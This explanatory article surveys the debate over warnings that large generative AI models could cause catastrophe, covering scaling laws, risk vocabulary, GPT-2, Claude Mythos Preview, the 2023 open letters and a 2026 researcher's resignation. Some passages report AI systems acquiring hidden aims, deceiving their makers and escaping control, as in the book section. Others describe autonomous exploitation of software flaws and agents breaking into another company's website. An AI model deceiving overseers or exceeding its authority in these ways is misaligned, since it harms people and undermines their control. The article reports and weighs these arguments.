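# Alarming predictions about very large generative AI models and their effect on the AI safety debate

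## What is being predicted, and what counts as alarmist?

Large generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on very large amounts of data to produce text, images or computer code. Developers have built larger and larger ones since 2019, and over the same years researchers, company heads and campaigners have warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe, by which some mean human extinction. The best-known warnings are the open letters of 2023. Critics reply that such warnings mislead the public, distract from the harm AI already does, serve the companies that build the models, or lead to bad law. Much of the disagreement arises because people are responding to different claims, so this section begins with what anyone can predict about these models.

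### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Developers train a text model in two stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the model as tokens (words or parts of words) and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as an assistant should. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), holds that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, the much simpler process of training a predictor.

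The score in pretraining is the loss: the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, as long as data and training time do not run short, the loss follows a simple formula in the number of parameters N:

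L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076, where Nc is about 8.8 × 10^13

Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a fall of 16%. The formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for a model with one billion parameters and about 1.99 for one with ten billion, which is somewhat beyond the sizes they tested. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. The smaller model is about as uncertain as a blind choice among eleven tokens, and the larger one as a choice among seven. Halving the loss by size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. But the gains are dependable, and a company that can work out beforehand how much a bigger budget will lower the loss has a reason to spend the money.

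Predicting what the lower loss will let a model do is much harder. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares the smooth curve with results on single tasks. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher model behaved similarly on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version reached 60%. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts, so performance on it can jump even while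 the average improves smoothly.

They add that some abilities stay unknown until somebody types an input that brings them out. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-play, and players soon got it to discuss anything they liked. Harmful abilities could be discovered in the same way. The curve is therefore consistent with both hope and fear, because an investor can count on the next model being better in general, but neither the investor nor the critic can tell from the curve whether that model will be able to design a drug or a weapon.

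Later work mostly supports this. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance jumped, wobbled, showed no trend or got worse with scale. They acknowledge that a different way of scoring removes some of the jumps, though not all. But according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), when the training data stay fixed, models with the same loss have the same abilities, though it is still hard to know in advance which abilities those will be.

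The newest figures suggest that the slow curve of 2020 does not limit how fast loss can fall. In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values come from OpenAI's own test data and can't be compared with those from the 2020 formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of AI catastrophe, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares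 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

Pretraining loss also does not fully account for progress in capability. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier of those models. A forecaster therefore has to predict both the loss and the capability at a given loss, and the 2020 law covers only the loss.

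### The vocabulary of catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of this definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts a civilisation's permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use the term only for extinction, because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. Related terms can cover harms far short of extinction. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, suggest tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as a mark of an "extreme" risk.

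Immediate harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, disinformation, fraud and job loss. In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) cite hiring systems that mark down résumés with feminine-sounding content and the traumatic, badly paid work contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI.

Warnings of extinction often rely on two hypothetical developments. Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then speed up the process further. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, traces the idea of such an "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good in 1965 and credits Bostrom's 2014 book with the fullest philosophical case that superintelligence is dangerous. More recently, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting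 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models, with enough further training, could already yield an AI that outdoes human AI researchers, and that this AI could most likely build still smarter ones. Critch and Krueger maintain that extinction requires neither development, because an AI system could be dangerous enough without reaching even human-level intelligence, so proving superintelligence impossible would not answer every warning.

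P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable. The term began partly as a joke, but people in government and industry now use it seriously. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for estimating p(doom), and "doom" can mean permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Two people with the same p(doom) may therefore be worried about different events. Each person weighs how fast AI will develop, how well governments will cope, and how hard it will be to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend (alignment).

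### Four kinds of statement

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, preferably by a date. According to the overfeed.news summary of his post, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. People can check this when a model reaches that loss, though they may disagree about what counts as "transformative". In the same post, he writes that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. This claim is weaker than a forecast, because a 2027 without such advances would not refute it.

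Giving an outcome a probability is different from predicting that it will happen. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Critch and Krueger quote, the median answer was a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. No single event can show whether such an estimate is right or wrong. Readers also confuse probabilities with the share of people who hold a view. Shevlane and colleagues report that 36% of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. That figure is a share of researchers, not the probability of a catastrophe, which those researchers might have considered anything from slight to large.

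A scenario describes a path by which something could happen. Critch and Krueger, for example, imagine companies that run without people. Idealists set up the first ones, in finance or manufacturing, for the sake of efficiency or transparency. Others follow in mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the raw materials. If the companies can at some point sustain and expand an economy among themselves, humans have nothing left to bargain with, and the machine economy's waste and demand for resources endanger them, although nobody in particular decided to launch it. Critch and Krueger state plainly that they do not predict this, so calling the story unlikely does not contradict them. A critic of the scenario needs to identify a step that would fail.

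A call to action is a claim about what somebody ought to do. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Larsen and colleagues go further and call slowing down extremely necessary and urgent. Facts alone cannot settle such a claim, because it also depends on the action's drawbacks and what people stand to lose. A person can consistently put the chance of extinction at 5% and demand drastic measures, or put it at 30% and oppose a particular measure as useless.

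People easily confuse the four in public discussion. A newspaper may report a scenario as a forecast, or a campaigner may cite a probability as though it were enough to justify a law. The people who made the original statements then face criticism for claims they did not make, though some of them are careless in the same way.

### Framing, alarmism and three separate questions

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out more than others. For example, the median respondent to the 2016 survey gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome and a 20% chance to an extremely good one, so "experts see a one-in-twenty chance of disaster" and "experts expect more good than harm" are both accurate headlines. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study that identified four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and "effective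 accelerationism", the view that faster development is the right course. A news story can use any one of these narratives without being inaccurate.

Calling a warning alarmist is a more serious accusation, because it means the warning overstated what the evidence supported at the time. A warning of a 5% chance of harm does not become alarmist because the harm never happens, just as a wild guess does not become well supported because it comes true.

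*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the charge. Luccioni and LaCroix describe the public mood as a moral panic, a term from sociology for outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. In the classic cases, officials and newspapers stir up fear of a marginal group. They argue that the heads of AI companies are stirring up fear of their own products, because saying that a technology could destroy civilisation also implies that it is powerful and valuable. They add that "AI" refers to many different kinds of system, so fear of an imagined superintelligence spreads to systems that have little in common with it. This is a good point about vocabulary, but "moral panic" is an awkward measure for warnings about the future, because it compares outrage with harm that people can already observe. Whether the fear of extinction is excessive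 depends on how likely extinction is, and calling the fear a moral panic does not settle that question.

The accusation of alarmism mixes three questions: whether a warning is true, whether the person giving it is sincere, and what effects it has. Each needs its own evidence. The models and the arguments about them are evidence of whether the warning is true. What the speakers do and stand to gain is evidence of their sincerity, and opinion, laws and behaviour are evidence of the warning's effects.

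Whether a warning is sound, whether it is sincere and what effect it has are separate questions, and critics who agree on two of them can disagree on the third. Schneier and Sanders disparage the "doomsayers" but grant that "they mean the words they use". They call the warning hype about hypothetical risks, citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks that people would see such dangers coming in time to change course. They also fear that it distracts from more urgent concerns. Luccioni and LaCroix agree that the warnings are inflated and distracting, but treat those from company heads as a tool for gaining money and influence. A chief executive might also warn of a real danger purely to impress investors, or an honest scientist with a sound argument might frighten a parliament into passing a bad law.

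Much of the criticism of alarming predictions about AI does not address whether they are true. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records speakers who say that talk of extinction obscures present harms, that science fiction has conditioned people to be afraid, that the talk comes from male status anxiety, or that it resembles a new religion. The first complaint is about the effects of the talk, and the others are mainly about where the belief comes from. A belief with an embarrassing origin may still be correct, but complaints about its origin do give some reason to check the evidence more carefully.

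### Bad discussion as a danger in itself

In June 2020, Critch and Krueger judged that existing AI systems posed no existential risk, but they listed poor public discussion among the conditions that could contribute to one. They reason that a society has to recognise and discuss a danger before it can deal with it, and they name several ways the discussion could go wrong. One is alarmism, where people raise so many worries that turn out to be unreasonable that listeners stop listening, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Researchers might also come to regard information about the risks as too dangerous to share, or the subject might sound too much like a film for anyone to take seriously.

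The remaining way is political polarisation. If views on AI risk become a sign of party loyalty, people will judge an argument by who makes it. Critch and Krueger point to climate change, where belief in the United States closely follows party lines, and to research suggesting that climate scientists understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. In the AI debate too, accusations of alarmism can do damage, as alarmism itself can, because experts who fear the label may keep quiet about a danger they believe in.

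This is an argument by analogy, and Critch and Krueger offered no measurements from the AI debate to support it. It also depends on there being a real danger that a confused public could overlook; if there is none, bad discussion wastes money and attention but does not lead to extinction. Polarisation may not take the form they feared, either. Luccioni and LaCroix call opposition to data centres one of the most bipartisan issues of the November 2026 American midterm elections, although that opposition has at least as much to do with electricity and water as with extinction. Critch and Krueger recommended monitoring whether AI researchers feel able to tell one another and the public honestly what they think the technology will do, and whether public and expert opinion about the risks agree. They proposed no technical remedy.

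## How have the warnings been made and received?

### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

In 2020 Critch and Krueger worried that people might stop listening to warnings. AI researchers had recently quarrelled in public over a warning about GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt for about a page and mostly stay on the subject. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced the model on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam. It therefore published only a version with about a twelfth of the parameters, and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

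OpenAI's announcement did not discuss extinction, and its evidence was thin, consisting mainly of samples that OpenAI admitted to picking by hand. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable text about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI had no cases of misuse to report and no test of whether the text fooled anyone. It called the decision to delay release an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and accepted that other laboratories could rebuild the model. It hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss what they should and shouldn't publish.

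Many machine-learning researchers thought the announcement was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had sent the details to selected journalists in advance, on condition that they all publish at the same time, and The Next Web quotes the researcher Matt Gardner complaining that reporters saw the large model before any scientist he knew of. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human might spread fake news too, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Newspapers had also gone well beyond what OpenAI wrote. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher whose post on the affair appears at Zeus News, cites the Guardian, which told readers in a headline to brace for the robot apocalypse. OpenAI's staff later explained that they did not know that GPT-2 was dangerous, but weren't certain that it was safe.

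Lipton agreed that machines able to write realistic text posed a risk, and had himself trained a network to forge product reviews in 2015. But he thought withholding the model achieved nothing, because dozens of other laboratories could have produced it within a month or two. According to VentureBeat, Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia argued that secrecy hurt students and researchers with few resources and did little to stop malicious users from replicating the model. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have published the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

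According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy were mostly glad that somebody had begun to develop norms for publishing research that others could misuse, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The norms had some effect. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would release it in defiance of OpenAI, but he kept it private after talking to OpenAI and others.

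OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and by August it had begun to gather the evidence it had lacked in February. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped to select the samples. By then, OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. In November it published the full version. Readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the version already public, so withholding it no longer had much benefit. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

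Critics could fairly say that the harm had not occurred, but the nine months to November don't show what people would have done with the full model in February. Until November, the largest version OpenAI had published was half the size of the full one, and OpenAI conceded that it could not see every threat. People have since used better models for the disinformation and fraud on OpenAI's list. The warning, which newspapers reported as being about GPT-2, was probably wrong about that model but right about where the technology was heading.

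### The nearest case since: Claude Mythos Preview

For seven years the other large developers instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic broke with this policy and announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not offer to the public. Jack Clark, who had defended the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director, was by then a co-founder of Anthropic, as were Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had both signed the 2019 announcement.

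The danger this time was hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because both attackers and defenders could use this ability, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and restricted them to defensive work. Extinction was again not the reason for the limits. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from the model to be low and noted that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

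Anthropic offered much more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. The Decoder lists a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in the video software FFmpeg that an automated testing tool had missed five million times. When given known weaknesses in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. However, outsiders could check only a fraction of the findings, because most of the flaws had not yet been fixed and Anthropic could not safely describe them.

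An independent test gave similar but more modest results. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the institute tested it against systems with almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors saw roughly what they had expected.

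The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the ability was not new, because Anthropic's previous model had already found more than 500 serious flaws. That is a good point about finding flaws, but it does not cover the Firefox result, where the large change was in turning a flaw into a working attack.

Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that its filters block risky requests about biology and computer security and pass most of them to a weaker model. Just over a week before the release, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus describes the pattern as "Scare, hype, release" and says some of the same people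 did this with GPT-2.

The sequence fits his description, but it also fits Anthropic's statement in April that it would release such models widely once it had built safeguards. The release also didn't show whether the safeguards were good enough. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the White House used national-security powers that same month to force Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, offline worldwide. A successor to Fable 5 has since gone on general release.

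### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

The best-known warning between the releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. They noted that the largest models had grown from a few hundred million parameters to 1.6 trillion in two years, and that laboratories seemed to be competing over size without considering the expense or who was harmed.

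They argued that training consumes energy, and that the people who suffer most from climate change seldom benefit from an English-language model. They asked whether it was fair for the Maldives to suffer the environmental harm from a technology that nobody was building in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They also argued that the training text is too vast for anyone to inspect. It over-represents young people and rich countries, and later filtering tends to keep the dominant point of view. As a result, they said, the models absorb racist and misogynistic associations and can amplify them.

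They also argued that a language model does not understand anything. They called it a stochastic (random) parrot because it stitches together sequences of words according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. In their view, readers supply the meaning themselves and can easily mistake fluent text for knowledge. They recommended that developers weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before they start, budget for documenting their data, collect no more than they can document, and look for research directions other than ever larger models.

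The evidence came mostly from other people's studies, and some of it was shaky. The most striking number was an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The procedure was an automated search through many possible designs, which takes far more computation than training one model. Patterson and colleagues (2021), most of them Google engineers, recalculated the emissions in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* and concluded that the true figure was 88 times smaller. The general concern about energy use has held up better than the estimate, now that electricity for data centres has become a political issue.

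Bender and colleagues' claim about understanding has held up less well. They wrote that language models succeed only at tasks a system can approach by manipulating linguistic form. Models that began as next-word predictors have since produced new mathematics, so either the claim was wrong or "form" covers much more than most readers assumed.

The paper became famous before it was published. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of the company's employees. She replied that she would plan her departure if Google could not explain the demand, and the next day the company told her that it accepted her resignation. She says it fired her. Google employees protested, newspapers covered the dispute, and the phrase "stochastic parrot" entered general use, usually to belittle the models. In December 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was a stochastic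 parrot "and so r u". He was responding to the insult and did not mention the paper's points about energy and data.

Bender and colleagues warned about large models because they thought the systems were less capable than they seemed and that people would trust them too much. Their reasons were almost the opposite of those given by people who fear AI could cause human extinction.

### Three warnings in the spring of 2023

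OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people tried a large language model for the first time. Fear was part of the coverage from early on. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, collected articles that mentioned ChatGPT up to 20 May 2023 and looked closely at those that touched on education. Her theme of vulnerability, fear and existential risk appeared in 17 of 44 articles in Canada's Globe and Mail, almost as many as the 19 that marvelled at the technology's abilities. It appeared in only 2 of 11 in The Economist. The theme includes worries much milder than extinction, and education stories are a small part of the news, so the counts don't measure how often newspapers wrote about human extinction.

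On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signers wanted to use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit.

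The letter's reasons for a six-month pause ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to non-human minds that might outnumber and replace people. That breadth helped it gather more than 30,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk, but left unclear which danger the pause would address. The letter cited earlier research as evidence, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors replied that the letter was wrong about the dangers. The letter also quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

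No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail, but that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk announced his own AI company in July.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. On 29 March he published an article in Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the obvious result would be that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He gave no measurements, but argued that nobody knew how to make such a system care about human beings, and that a system that did not care would have other uses for the atoms they are made of. He added that humanity would have to succeed at the first attempt, because a failure would kill everyone.

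Because Yudkowsky was certain of his prediction, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, which governments should enforce by air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the prediction the next day, people in the room laughed. For those who accept Yudkowsky's premises, the proposal makes sense, because some risk of nuclear war is better than certain extinction. For those who doubt them, the same reasoning shows how dangerous it would be to act on a mistaken certainty.

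By contrast, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, asked for almost nothing. Its statement of 30 May, only one sentence long, calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or mechanism and proposes no policy. The organisers said that many experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would let them do so together.

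The one-sentence statement on extinction risk succeeded in showing that people inside the field shared the fear. Its several hundred first signers included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But signing such a short statement shows only that they took the danger seriously. One signer might have put the probability of extinction at 1% and another at 50%, and the chief executives who signed went on building the systems in question.

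Within a day, a researcher on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human intelligence in all areas) replied in The Conversation that ChatGPT was nowhere near superintelligence, because the models behind it learn slowly and need immense amounts of text to form concepts that people pick up from a few examples. He also argued against the assumption that enough intelligence brings limitless power, remarking that if it did, more scientists would be billionaires. He added that established companies could profit from the fear.

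His argument about learning described the models of 2023 fairly, but it is weak as a forecast, because a model that learns slowly can still be very capable after training on most of the internet. His argument about power is harder to dismiss. An AI has to act through computers, money, machinery and people, and each of these can slow it down or stop it. Those who predict catastrophe need to explain how a system would get past these obstacles, and Yudkowsky's article in Time spent only a few lines on this.

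### A book and a call for prohibition in 2025

Yudkowsky made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They mean the title as a literal prediction that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how AI models are made. Nobody designs a model's behaviour piece by piece, and engineers cannot tell from its trained parameters what it is aiming at. A model that behaves well in training may therefore have acquired aims that match its makers' wishes only under training conditions. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. They also argue that a superintelligence would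 be far better at pursuing its odd aims than people would be at stopping it, and that it would use up what humans need to live even if it did not hate them. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers, and stress that the details are invented and only the ending is a prediction.

They ask for an international treaty that would halt the race. It would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring, and would make it illegal to publish research on more powerful methods.

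The book became a bestseller and drew praise from some unexpected people. Bruce Schneier, who had disparaged "doomsayers" two years earlier, recommended it to both sceptics and believers. Adam Becker, reviewing it for The Atlantic, called it shallow. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk and takes the risk seriously, made a more useful objection in *More Was Possible* (2025). She argued that the claim that humanity gets only one attempt depends on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful in a sudden leap, which Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. If AI improves step by step, developers can study the failures of weaker systems and correct them before a stronger one arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that lessons from a weak system may not hold for one strong enough to deceive its makers. The disagreement is therefore about how much developers can learn from the behaviour of today's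 models about how much stronger ones will behave.

In October the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its 2023 letter had called for a six-month pause, after which the laboratories could have resumed regardless of what they had learned. Under the new proposal, they would have to persuade scientists and the public before they could begin.

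Hinton and Bengio signed again. So did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. More than 100,000 people added their names. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign this statement, which would have forbidden what they were openly trying to build. Three of them had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, which required nothing of them.

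The statement's conditions are also its weakness. The 2023 letter named a model, GPT-4, as its threshold, but superintelligence has no agreed test. The signers did not specify who would declare that a consensus existed, or how scientists could reach one about a system that nobody was allowed to build. No government adopted the prohibition, and the companies continued their work.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

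On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his main charge that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while staff at Anthropic had but raced anyway, believing that any rival who got there first would be less careful.

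In his best-known sentence, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone before the decade is over. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes him as saying that executives choose sensible words for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He offered no documents. He complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. As The Next Web points out, he did not accuse them of faking that work.

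Evan Hubinger, who leads research on aligning AI systems at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

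This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence about the danger itself. Three people who stayed at the company confirmed what a departing colleague had said about its beliefs, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before they were due to go on sale to the public. But Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about an unprecedented event, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put it far lower. The figure was also not especially high for the field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. However, that survey set no deadline, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years.

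Some of the reception changed what the two men had said. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, attributes to Coxon, at least in its headline, a belief he had said his colleagues held. Cal Newport went further in the title of his reply, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, though nobody had threatened anyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* found that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible blunder or calculated marketing before the share sale. It also gives a good reason for the shock. Inside a laboratory, people can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but nobody would board an aircraft on those odds.

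Newport argues that Hubinger must be talking about one kind of AI agent, not AI in general. This kind of agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without alarm. The hazardous ones, he writes, combine hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few limits on what the program may execute, and days of unsupervised running. The companies could stop developing these tomorrow and lose almost no revenue.

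The list is useful because it turns a vague fear into features that a regulator could look for. But the claim about revenue is doubtful. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its head of product management recommended the model for very long projects that might run overnight, so the company expects customers to pay for at least the long unsupervised runs. Hubinger's fear was about superintelligence, and Newport doubts that language-model agents can ever become superintelligent. He supports this opinion only briefly, saying that the models' abilities are uneven and more limited than people think.

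### Why this warning spread

Associated Press reporter Kaitlyn Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that the thread had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and by 10 September Forlini counted over 150 million views. Views are the safer measure, since X records one whenever a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several. Even so, no earlier warning had drawn comparable attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about one million in two days.

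Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares these cases and doubts that the argument made the difference, since more senior people had already made it. Hinton, for example, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the same danger. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to a change in the audience. In 2023 data centres were not yet a political issue, and a warning had to succeed on its merits alone. American opinion turned against data centres in February and March of 2026, and by September many people were already angry with the industry over electricity and jobs.

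Public resentment explains the general reaction to AI warnings that year better than it explains the response to Coxon's thread. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. (Lichtenberg gives over 1,100 signers and Nolan over 1,300.) The public was equally resentful then, and the signers were far more important than Coxon, yet the letter caused much less of a stir. Something about the thread, or about the days that followed, must have mattered as well.

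Forlini suggests that Coxon's great confidence mattered, as did Hubinger's agreement, which came almost at once from inside the company. She adds that OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of another company, Hugging Face, that summer, which gave people a concrete picture of an AI out of control. Most readers can also understand a sentence about everyone dying without the explanation they would need for a letter about "pacing".

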